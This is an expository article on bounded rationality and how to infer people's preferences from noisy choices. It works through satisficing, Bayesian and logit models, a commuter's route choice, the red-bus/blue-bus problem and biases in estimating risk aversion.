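# Modelling bounded rationality in human choice and inferring preferences from behaviour

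## Bounded rationality and the task of reading preferences from choices

Bounded rationality is choice by someone with limited information, attention, computation or time. The idea arose in opposition to the ideal decision maker of economic theory, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. It matters to anyone who wants to learn what people value by watching what they do. Economists estimate the benefits of a policy from purchases and savings, and designers of software and robots estimate a user's goals from clicks or demonstrations. Both need a model that links values to actions. If people choose imperfectly, the model should include those imperfections, which are hard to observe.

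### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory also needs a way to value gambles. Economists call a list of outcomes with a probability for each a prospect; an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* is an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The expected utility of a prospect P weights the utility u of each outcome x by its probability p and adds up the results:

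V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Someone who values every euro equally would value an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 at ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing were two-thirds, the gamble would be worth nothing to them. A more cautious person might value the loss at −25 and the gain at 20. The even gamble would then be worth −2.5 to her, so she would rather not play.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person's preferences take this form. She can rank any two prospects, and her rankings are transitive. If she ranks Q between P and R, some mixture of P and R is as good to her as Q. If she prefers P to Q, mixing both with the same third prospect in the same proportion does not change her preference. Her preferences then fix her utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

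In that theory, the person knows the probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended it to people who must estimate the probabilities themselves. As Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) recount in *Simon's bounded rationality*, he found conditions under which a person's preferences determine a set of beliefs and a utility function together. On this account, choice always depends on both what the person wants and what she thinks will happen.

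### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). On this definition, a person who picks X from a set that also contains Y reveals that X is at least as good as Y for her. This works only if her choices are consistent. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference states the minimum requirement: if she picks X when Y is available, she must never pick Y and not X from another set containing both.

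A person can violate the axiom without being confused. Suppose a guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but on the next visit, when the host offers tea or cocaine, she goes home. Her choice between tea and home has reversed only because she has learned something about her host. Choices that satisfy the axiom can also mislead an observer about preferences. A shopper with a settled but false belief that one brand of painkiller is stronger will buy it every time, and an observer who reads the purchases as a taste for that brand will be wrong.

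Inferring "it is better for her" from "she chose it" therefore requires an assumption about how well people choose. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) point out that economists usually justify this inference by assuming that people choose correctly, and that every theory of welfare rests on some assumption that choices cannot test. In one of their examples, allowing for a mistake helps the observer infer a preference. After six heads in a row, a person asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, she asks for the opposite. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of one side the other is due, then she has each time attached blueberries to the side she thinks more likely, so she evidently prefers them. If she simply enjoys different pairings of berries and coins after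 different runs, the observer cannot tell from the same requests which berry she prefers.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. The same low savings rate could come from a household that cares little about the future or from one that cares a great deal but underestimates what health care will cost in old age.

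### Simon and satisficing

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, objected to the ideal chooser on more basic grounds. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he noted that the classical theory requires a person to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs, and know either what each action will lead to or the probabilities of its possible outcomes. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on knowledge and computation as constraints on the choice, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. He introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

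In Simon's alternative model, a person looks at only some of the available options and does not search for the best. She sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with her aspiration level as the dividing line, and examines options one after another until she finds a satisfactory one, which she takes. This procedure is now called satisficing. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. She would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon defended the two-valued scale on the grounds that offers often arrive one at a time, and she may have to answer each before she hears the next. The aspiration level can also move, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations,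 but in two positions he tried, a search for a "good enough" line needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

Satisficing makes it hard to infer preferences from choices. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, describe a traveller who looks through a bookshop before a flight, buys the first book that meets her requirements, and goes back for the best one only if none does. If two books meet them, she buys whichever she comes to first. She might have much preferred the other, but her purchase would not show it, because differences in utility above the threshold do not affect what she does. A record of only what someone chose from each set also cannot distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, add that a person who has not searched everything may be unaware of the better option. They use richer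 data, the provisional choices that people make while they are still thinking.

Aguiar and his co-authors use choice frequencies to infer more about preferences, but only by assuming that every item has some chance of coming first in the search. The satisfactory items are then those that the person sometimes picks from every set that contains them.

### The forward model and the inverse problem

A forward model predicts what a person will do, or the probability that she will do it, from her preferences, beliefs and limits. Satisficing is a forward model because the utilities, the threshold and the order of search determine the choice. The inverse problem is to infer her preferences from her choices, and any errors in the forward model carry over into that inference.

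*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person by her utilities, her beliefs, how she discounts the future and how much random noise there is in her actions, and infers all of these together. It does so because human errors tend to be systematic. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a model that allows only for random errors will infer from her behaviour that she wants to smoke. Such a model may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

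### Ten mornings on the way to work

The statistical vocabulary of the inverse problem fits on one small example. A driver can go to work by motorway or by a slower, scenic road along a lake. Over ten mornings she takes the lake road seven times. (Route choice is a live application: Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe work that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.)

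Suppose that she takes the lake road with probability q each morning, independently of her choices on other mornings. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. For any particular order of seven lake mornings and three motorway mornings, the likelihood is q⁷(1 − q)³, which is 0.00098 if q is 0.5, 0.00222 if q is 0.7 and 0.00048 if q is 0.9. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value of q that makes the data most probable, which here is 0.7.

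So far this is a frequency, not a preference. Several quite different drivers would behave this way:

- One has a mild liking for the lake and makes no mistakes. On three mornings in ten she is running late, and the minutes saved on the motorway then outweigh the view.
- Another has a strong liking for the lake and would choose it every day if she paid attention. On 60% of mornings she drives without thinking and takes either road with equal chance, so q = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.
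- A third does not care about scenery. She wants to arrive early and believes, wrongly, that the motorway jams whenever the sky is cloudy, as it is on seven mornings in ten.

For comparison, another possible account is that the driver is indifferent and tosses a coin. An observer can give each account a prior, the probability she assigns it before seeing any choices. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices under that account, and rescales the products to sum to one. The results are the posteriors, the probabilities she assigns to the accounts after seeing the choices. The priors below are invented.

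| Account of the driver | q | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild liking, no slips | 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.00222 | 0.451 |
| Strong liking, many slips | 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.00222 | 0.225 |
| False belief about traffic | 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.00222 | 0.225 |
| Indifference | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.00098 | 0.099 |

The ten mornings are evidence against indifference, and ten thousand more at the same rate would almost rule it out. But they would not help distinguish between the other three accounts. Mild liking started out twice as probable as strong liking with slips, and it would stay twice as probable however many mornings were observed, because the two accounts assign the same probability to every possible sequence of mornings.

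This is a failure of identification. A kind of data identifies a parameter if an unlimited amount of that data would determine the parameter uniquely. Counts of lake mornings identify q but not how much the driver likes the lake.

Other kinds of data might tell the three drivers apart. If roadworks added ten minutes to the lake road, the driver with the mild liking might give it up, while the one with the strong liking and the slips could still take it seven mornings in ten. Given an accurate traffic forecast, the third driver would take the motorway. A weather log would show that she takes the lake road under cloud, but a taste for lakes under cloud would also fit that log. It matters which account is true. If the council closed the lake road, the first driver would lose a little, the second would lose a lot, and the third would get to work sooner.

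### Choices in sequence

An action often matters mainly for the situations it leads to. The standard model of such choices is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. An MDP also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the value of a reward for every step the person has to wait for it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

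The drive to work can be modelled as an MDP with three states, Home, Lake and Office. From Home, the motorway gives a reward of 4 and leads straight to the Office. The lake road gives a reward of −1 because it begins with a slow climb. It leads to the Lake with probability 0.8; otherwise a closed gate diverts the driver to the Office. At the Lake she can stop and look, for a reward of 8, or drive through, for a reward of 2. Both actions lead to the Office, where no more rewards follow. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

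The way to solve this is backwards. From the Office there is nothing more to gain. At the Lake the best action is to stop, so being there is worth 8. At Home the motorway is worth 4, and the lake road is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0) = 4.76. She should take the lake road. The numbers 4 and 4.76 are Q-values: the expected total reward, discounted for delay, of taking an action now and continuing in a specified way, in this case the best way. Writing V(s) for the value of being in state s and acting optimally from then on, the general rule is the Bellman equation:

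V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Q-value of action a. The equation defines V in terms of itself. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to it.

Simon's house seller faces a problem of the same form. In an appendix, he derived the lowest offer she should accept each day, which equals the price she can expect if she refuses that day and acts optimally afterwards. She would need almost complete information about all later offers to calculate it. Simon thought a realistic seller would start with a high asking price and adjust it as offers came in.

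The inverse problem has more unknowns here. If an observer sees the driver take the motorway, there are several possible explanations. The driver may be impatient, since a γ of 0.5 reduces the value of the lake road to 2.2. She may think the gate is open only half the time, which reduces it to 2.6. Or she may care less for the view, and a reward of 5 for stopping also gives 2.6. If she always takes the lake road instead, even an observer who knows everything else about her can infer only that the view is worth more than about 6.9 to her, so it could be 7 or 700. Rawat and Rust treat this as a basic difficulty for both economics and machine learning, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

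This model also doesn't fit the driver, who took the lake road on seven of the ten mornings. Someone who solves the Bellman equation and has a single best action takes it every time, so she should have taken the lake road on all ten. A common explanation in econometrics is that the driver knows something the observer does not, such as how late she is, so her choices look random to the observer even though each is optimal. Another is that she sometimes makes mistakes. In either case, the forward model has to turn values into probabilities, most often with the logit choice rule, which makes a better option more likely to be chosen but never certain.

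## The logit choice rule and its noise parameter

The driver's ten mornings may have differed in ways the observer did not notice. But people often change their answers even in a laboratory, where researchers can ask them the same question twice under almost identical conditions. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had people make the same 100 choices between two gambles on two separate occasions. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky presented ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, recount that a large fraction of his subjects gave different answers to the same question.

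Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, measured how often people reverse their choices when a question is repeated. They analysed the choices of 155 people who each faced 47 pairs of gambles four times, with prizes between −£1 and £5. Nobody learned the result of a gamble during the session, and at the end the experimenters played out one chosen gamble for real money. Two answers by the same person to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time, so about one comparison in five showed a reversal. Repeating the questions in the same order did not change this rate, which suggests that the reversals were not caused by the question a person had just seen.

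Reversals are more common when the options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, had 103 students choose four times from each of 37 pairs of lotteries, and used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utilities. All but three students were inconsistent on at least one pair. Across all students and pairs, the four choices were not all the same in 18.79% of cases, and inconsistency was more common when the estimated utilities were nearly equal. A useful model of noisy choice should therefore make the probability of choosing an option depend on how much better or worse it is than the others.

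### The rule and two ways to derive it

The logit choice rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax or Boltzmann choice, gives an option a with utility u(a) the probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σₓ exp(λu(x))

where the sum runs over all the options x in the set. The precision λ is zero or positive. With two options a and b, the formula reduces to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[u(a) − u(b)]))

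so only the utility gap between them matters. If a is better by 1, she chooses it 50% of the time at precision 0, 73% at precision 1, 88% at precision 2 and 99.3% at precision 5. As λ goes to infinity, she always chooses the better option.

One derivation starts from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options is the same in every set that contains both. If a person picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, she must still pick tea twice as often as coffee when juice is added to the menu, although she may pick each of them less often.

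The axiom leads to a formula if every option has some chance of being chosen. Take any option z as a reference, and let the weight w(x) be the odds of x against z, P(x)/P(z). By the axiom, these odds are the same in every set, and the odds of x against any other option y are w(x)/w(y). The probabilities in a set add up to one, so P(x) is w(x) divided by the sum of the weights in the set. Every weight is positive, so we can define u(x) as (ln w(x))/λ. Then w(x) = exp(λu(x)), which gives the logit rule.

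In this derivation the utilities are just relabelled odds. A researcher who has an independent measure V of what each option is worth, such as its expected utility, still has to decide how V determines the weights. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) describes two common choices. One is the logit rule, which sets the weight to exp(λV). The other, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in a 2002 study of risk aversion, sets it to V raised to the power λ. Both satisfy Luce's axiom, but their predictions differ. With V in pounds and λ = 1, the power version gives a two-thirds chance of taking £2 over £1 and the same chance of taking £20 over £10. The exponential version gives 73% for the first choice and more than 99.99% for the second.

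The other derivation comes from random utility models, which Daniel McFadden made a standard tool of applied economics in the 1970s. The person assigns each option x a total u(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a random shock, and takes the option with the highest total. The observer knows only how the shocks are distributed. Suppose they are independent draws from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, for which the chance that a shock is no greater than e is exp(−exp(−λe)). Its standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, so a higher precision λ means smaller shocks. Each option has a weight w(x) = exp(λu(x)), and W is the sum of these weights over the set.

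1. The chance that the total for option x is no greater than t is exp(−w(x)e^(−λt)).
2. If the total for option a equals t, then a wins when all the other totals are below t. The shocks are independent, so the chance of this is the product of the terms from step 1 for the other options, which is exp(−[W − w(a)]e^(−λt)).
3. Differentiating the expression in step 1 gives the probability density for a's total at t: λw(a)e^(−λt) exp(−w(a)e^(−λt)).
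4. Multiplying steps 2 and 3 gives λw(a)e^(−λt) exp(−We^(−λt)). Integrating over every possible t, with the substitution z = e^(−λt), leaves w(a) times the integral of exp(−Wz) from zero to infinity, which is w(a)/W.

This is the logit rule again. Economists have also derived it from the cost of paying attention, with no shocks to utility at all.

### Mistakes, changing tastes and unseen circumstances

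The formula is the same whatever the shocks represent. Wilcox notes that they may be noise in the person's perception or calculation, but that econometricians usually interpret them as factors that the person observes but the researcher does not. Rawat and Rust take the second view of sequential choice, which is natural for a commuter who is sometimes late. It is less convincing for laboratory gambles, where people change their answers within minutes although nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

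Another possibility is that tastes themselves vary. In a random preference model, the person draws a new utility function each time she chooses, perhaps a more or less cautious one, and follows it without error. She might switch between a safe gamble and a risky one, but if she always prefers more money to less, she would never take a gamble that was worse in every respect, whereas someone who makes mistakes would sometimes take one.

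Some people may also randomise on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva told their subjects that they would see each question three times in a row, and about 71% still gave mixed answers to at least one question. About 29% paid to have a coin decide for them at least once. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether ordinary inconsistency comes from a wish to randomise. Their students answered each question four times, then chose an urn containing four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. A student who wanted a three-to-one mixture could get it in either task, but the proportions in the two tasks did not match. In another of their experiments, people could pay to use a coin, but they did so only 4.5% of the time it was available, and 165 of the 221 participants never did. Some people like to randomise when offered an explicit way to do it, but this does not seem to be the main reason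 for inconsistent answers.

Whether the randomness in a person's choices comes from mistakes or from real changes in what is best for her may not matter for predicting choices from the same set of options, but it matters for welfare. Suppose her precision λ is 1 and she chooses between two options with utilities 1 and 0, so she picks the first 73% of the time. If her other choices are mistakes, her average utility is 0.73, and removing the worse option would raise it by 0.27, to 1. If the randomness comes from real shocks to her utility, she never makes a mistake, and removing an option can only hurt her. With extreme-value shocks, the average utility of the best available option is ln(Σₓ exp(λu(x)))/λ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this is ln(e + 1) = 1.31 with both options and 1 with only the first, so removing the second option lowers her average utility by 0.31.

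Even if the noise consists of mistakes, less noise need not mean better choices. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people became more consistent as they repeated the questions, but they came no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility. Instead, they increasingly followed simple rules of thumb.

### Probit and the tremble

Other distributions of the shocks give other choice rules. Normally distributed shocks give the probit model, which goes back to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement. For two options, its probabilities follow the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The two curves look very similar except when the gap between the options is large, where the normal curve approaches certainty faster.

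A tremble is a different kind of error, in which the person chooses at random with some fixed probability and otherwise takes the best option. The earlier driver who drove without thinking on 60% of mornings had a tremble. Camerer and Harless (1994) used a similar constant error rate to compare theories of risky choice across 23 data sets. Before then, researchers had usually just counted the answers that fitted each theory, ignoring any pattern in the answers that did not.

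The table below shows how often a person would choose the worse of two options under each model. To make the models comparable, all three are set to have an error rate of 26.9% when the utility gap is 1.

| Utility gap | Logit | Probit | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 37.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.9% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 26.9% |

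In a tremble model, a person is as likely to make a mistake when it would lose them a fortune as when it would lose them a penny. Evidence from repeated choices suggests that this is not a full account of people's errors. Agranov and Ortoleva divided most of their questions into "hard" and "easy" ones, and when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that the expected values differed by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs and by at least $15 in the easy ones. People were inconsistent in more than 33% of the hard cases and fewer than 7% of the easy ones. A tremble alone would produce the same rate of reversals in both.

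But people occasionally press the wrong key or misread a question, and the logit and probit models handle these mistakes badly. If someone picks an option that is worse by 6, that choice multiplies the likelihood by 0.0025 under the logit model in the table and by about 0.0001 under the probit model. The fitting procedure may then lower the precision for all of her choices to account for one mistake. One remedy is to combine the models by adding a small tremble to errors that depend on the utility gap. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared combinations of trembles, random preferences and added noise, using experimental data from two samples of 46 people.

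### Precision and the scale of utility

If a person chooses one of two options 73% of the time, the logit rule implies that the precision λ times the utility gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap could be 1 with λ = 1, or 10 with λ = 0.1. Observing more choices cannot distinguish these cases, because all pairs of values with the same product predict the same choice probabilities. An observer of logit choices can therefore infer utilities only up to scale, learning that one gap is twice as large as another but not how large either is.

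In practice, researchers fix the scale by choosing a unit. Suppose the observer of the driver also knows how long each road takes. On ten ordinary mornings the lake road takes 5 minutes longer than the motorway, and she chooses it seven times. On ten mornings with roadworks it takes 15 minutes longer, and she chooses it three times. Measure utility in minutes of driving time, and let v be the number of extra minutes that the view is worth to her. If the lake road takes m minutes longer, then

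P(lake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(v − m)))

There are two unknowns, v and λ. To fit them, write P₅ and P₁₅ for the probabilities of taking the lake road on the two kinds of morning. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the twenty choices. It is easier to work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

ln L = 7 ln P₅ + 3 ln(1 − P₅) + 3 ln P₁₅ + 7 ln(1 − P₁₅)

The next step is to try values of v and λ and keep the pair with the highest result.

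| v (minutes) | λ (per minute) | P₅ | P₁₅ | ln L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −13.86 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −12.48 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −12.22 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −13.03 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.38 | −12.46 |

A computer does the same search more systematically, starting from a guess and adjusting the values to increase ln L until it stops rising. Here the best values are v = 10, meaning the view is worth ten minutes to her, and λ = 0.17. Together they reproduce the observed shares exactly. But twenty mornings are too few to rule out the first row of the table, where she tosses a coin every day. Its log-likelihood is only 1.65 lower, which is too small a difference to reject it by the usual 5% test. With ten times as many mornings in the same proportions, the difference would be 16.5 and the test would easily reject the coin toss.

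The observer can estimate v because her choices were inconsistent. If she had always taken the lake road on ordinary mornings and never during roadworks, the observer would know only that the view was worth between 5 and 15 minutes, and the likelihood would keep rising with λ, with no best finite value. The estimate of ten minutes also depends on the assumed form of the noise. A tremble model, in which she chooses at random on 60% of mornings and otherwise does what is best, would produce the same shares, 0.7 and 0.3, for any v between 5 and 15, so it fits the twenty mornings just as well. The observer would need mornings with other delays to tell the two models apart. At 9 extra minutes, the fitted logit model predicts that she will take the lake road 54% of the time, while the tremble model always predicts 70% or 30%, except at an exact tie.

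Comparing two people requires more caution. Suppose a second driver takes the lake road six times out of ten on ordinary mornings and four times out of ten during roadworks. The same calculation gives v = 10 and λ = 0.08, about half the first driver's precision. The observer can infer that both drivers would give up ten minutes for the view, but not whether the second pays less attention or cares only half as much about both time and scenery. Measuring everything in minutes hides this ambiguity because it treats a minute as equally important to both drivers.

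The unit also affects the precision. If time were measured in hours instead of minutes, the first driver's precision would be 60 times larger, about 10, though her behaviour would be the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, state that multiplying all payoffs by s divides the fitted precision by s. They fitted the logit rule to language models' moves in several games, and because of this scaling they warn against comparing the fitted precisions between games with different payoff scales or with estimates for humans. They also report a version without units, which is the precision multiplied by the average range of utilities in a decision.

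Changing the unit is different from changing the stakes. A researcher who records the same prizes in pence instead of pounds must divide the precision by 100 to keep the predictions the same. If she instead pays people a hundred times as much, the logit rule with a fixed precision predicts that they will make far fewer mistakes, and this prediction about behaviour could be false.

Researchers can also change the scale unintentionally. Wilcox gives an example from research on risk, where two common formulas for the utility of an amount of money z are z^(1−ρ) and z^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), and a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. For any ρ below 1, the two formulas describe the same preferences, since one is a multiple of the other. But the multiple depends on ρ. It is 2 for a person with ρ = 0.5 and 4 for a person with ρ = 0.75. A researcher who gives both people the same precision under the second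 formula is therefore assuming, in terms of the first, that the more cautious person is twice as precise and so makes fewer mistakes.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Under the logit rule, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(λ[u(a) − u(b)]), which does not involve any third option.

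The standard counterexample concerns a town where half the commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue and runs them on the same route at the same times. Commuters do not care about the colour, so we would expect half to keep driving, a quarter to take a red bus and a quarter to take a blue one. The logit rule cannot predict this because it keeps the odds of car to red bus at one to one. Since commuters like the red and blue buses equally, the rule predicts that a third will choose each option, which means a third of the drivers would switch to a bus.

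The same mistake distorts inferences about preferences. If an observer sees shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and fits a logit model with a precision of 1, they will conclude that the car's utility is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than that of either bus. The same method would have found no difference between the car and the bus before the repainting, which added an option to the observer's list but did not change people's preferences.

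The random utility derivation has this problem because it assumes that the shocks are independent. A commuter who feels like taking the bus today feels the same about both colours, so the two buses should share a shock. As the textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* explains, different assumptions about the shocks lead to different models. Extreme-value shocks that are correlated within groups of similar options give the nested logit. Normal shocks that may be correlated give the multinomial probit. Letting the weights that people put on an option's features vary at random gives the mixed logit.

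The nested logit puts the two buses in a group, or nest, and adds a parameter μ between 0 and 1 that falls as the shocks within the nest become more alike. With the precision set to 1, the nest as a whole has the weight

[exp(u(red)/μ) + exp(u(blue)/μ)]^μ

and competes with the car, whose weight is exp(u(car)). Within the nest, the two buses then divide their joint share by a logit rule with precision 1/μ. If all three utilities are zero, the nest has a weight of 2^μ and the car has a weight of 1. At μ = 1 the shocks are independent, the buses together get 2/3, and the model is the ordinary logit again. At μ = 0.5 they get 59%. As μ approaches 0 they get 1/2, a quarter for each colour. The analyst has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for two buses that differ only in paint but harder for, say, a bus, a tram and a shared taxi.

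The mixed logit lets preferences differ between people. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to any bus by 4 units of utility, the other half prefer any bus to the car by 4, and everyone has a precision of 1. When there is only a red bus, half of all commuters drive. When a blue bus is added, 96.5% of the first group and 0.9% of the second still drive, which averages to 48.7%, and each colour of bus gets 25.7%. This is close to the natural answer, even though every commuter follows the ordinary logit rule, because almost everyone who takes the blue bus would otherwise have taken the red one. However, adding an option still cannot change the odds between two existing options for any single commuter. If one person drives on half her mornings because her mood varies, the model will help only if the weights vary between her mornings as well as between people.

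## Telling noise from taste in choices under risk

A commuter's choice of road depends on many things that an observer cannot see. In a laboratory choice between gambles, the researcher sets the prizes and probabilities and tells them to the participant. In the simplest model, the only unknowns are then how much the participant dislikes risk and how noisily she chooses. Even here, the form of noise the researcher assumes can change the inferred attitude to risk.

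### When a more cautious person seems to take more risks

Most of these studies give an amount of money z the utility

u(z) = z^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln z if r = 1

This is one of the formulas from Wilcox's example above, with r in place of ρ. Economists call r the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, because multiplying all the prizes by the same number does not change which gamble the person prefers. Someone with r = 0 cares only about the average prize, and a higher r means more caution.

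An even chance of $10 or $1 pays $5.50 on average. A person with r = 1 would value it the same as a certain $3.16, and a person with r = 10 the same as a certain $1.08. Without noise, everyone with r above about 0.64 would choose a sure $4 over this gamble.

Suppose instead that they follow the logit rule with a precision of 5. At r = 1, the sure sum has a utility of ln 4 = 1.386 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ ln 10 + ½ ln 1 = 1.151. The gap is 0.235, so the probability of taking the $4 is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.235)), or 76%. The same calculation for other people gives:

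| r | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Utility gap in favour of $4 | Probability of taking $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.50 | −1.500 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | $4.33 | −0.162 | 31% |
| 1 | $3.16 | 0.235 | 76% |
| 2 | $1.82 | 0.300 | 82% |
| 3 | $1.41 | 0.221 | 75% |
| 10 | $1.08 | 0.056 | 57% |

The probability that a person takes the $4 peaks at 83% when r is about 1.6, then falls towards 50% as r increases. If she takes the $4 76% of the time, r = 1 and r = 2.82 fit equally well for an observer who knows that her precision is 5. But someone with r = 1 would accept as little as $3.16 instead of the gamble, and someone with r = 2.82 as little as $1.45. If she takes the $4 95% of the time, no value of r fits, and the maximum likelihood estimate is about 1.6 however cautious she is.

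The reason is the scale of the utility function. When r is above 1, the utility of every amount from $1 upwards lies between −1/(r − 1) and 0. At r = 10, this range is only 0.11 wide. A very cautious person regards $1 as far worse than $4, and $4 as almost as good as $10, but the differences in utility are tiny, so noise of a fixed size outweighs them. The error is to assume that people with different values of r have the same precision on this scale.

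Larger prizes make the problem worse. If the choice is between a sure $400 and an even chance of $1,000 or $100, nobody's preference changes, but the peak moves from r = 1.6 to r = 0.8. Recording the original prizes in cents instead of dollars has the same effect, although the participants face the same choice.

Wilcox found the problem in pairs of gambles with the same average prize, one more spread out than the other. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that it arises for any two gambles where less cautious people prefer one and more cautious people prefer the other. If the model adds independent noise with the same distribution to the utility of each gamble, there is always a level of r above which more caution means a higher probability of taking the riskier one. This is true of both logit and probit. As the prizes grow, this level falls towards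 the value of r at which a person is indifferent between the two.

Asking more questions helps tell noise from taste. If the sure sum were $2 instead of $4, the person with r = 1 would take it 9% of the time and the person with r = 2.82 would take it 65% of the time. But the estimates can still be biased. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices 253 Danes made in 36 pairs of gambles, and in 23 of the pairs the turning point was below r = 0.75. Adding noise to the utilities gave an average r of 0.66, and adding it to r itself gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The gap is wider for cautious people, as the theory predicts, though this does not prove that the higher estimates are right. The same flaw can affect estimates of impatience, but in these data the two methods gave similar discount rates, 0.27 and 0.26.

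### Repairing the model

One fix is to let more cautious people have a higher precision. Wilcox estimated r and the precision separately for each of 53 people who had made 500 choices in an experiment by John Hey. The logarithm of the precision rose almost linearly with r. This is equivalent to giving everyone the same precision but measuring money in units of about £69 instead of £1. For the experiment's prizes of £0 to £150, this adjustment was enough to make more cautious people more likely to choose the safer gamble. It would fail for prizes of £100, £150 and £200, because the utilities of very cautious people would again be very close together.

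Wilcox therefore proposed adjusting the scale for each choice. His contextual utility model divides the utility gap by the range of utilities in the pair. If S is the safer gamble and T the riskier one, then

P(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ [U(S) − U(T)] / [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)]))

where U is expected utility. The idea comes partly from experiments on hearing, in which people confuse a given tone with others more often when the experimenter uses a wider range of tones. In the example, the gap at r = 10 is only 0.056, but the range from $1 to $10 is 0.111, so the ratio is 0.5. At r = 1 the ratio is 0.235/2.303, or 0.10. The ratio now rises with caution, and so does the probability of taking the $4.

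Apesteguia and Ballester prefer a random-parameter model, in which the noise affects r instead of the utilities. This is a random preference model in which r is the only taste that varies, so the person takes the $4 whenever the r she draws is above 0.64. If the noise around her usual r has a logistic distribution with precision κ, she takes the $4 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−κ(r − 0.64))), which always rises with her usual r. The table sets both precisions so that the models agree with the ordinary logit at r = 1.

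| r | Contextual utility (λ = 11.5) | Random parameter (κ = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 39% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

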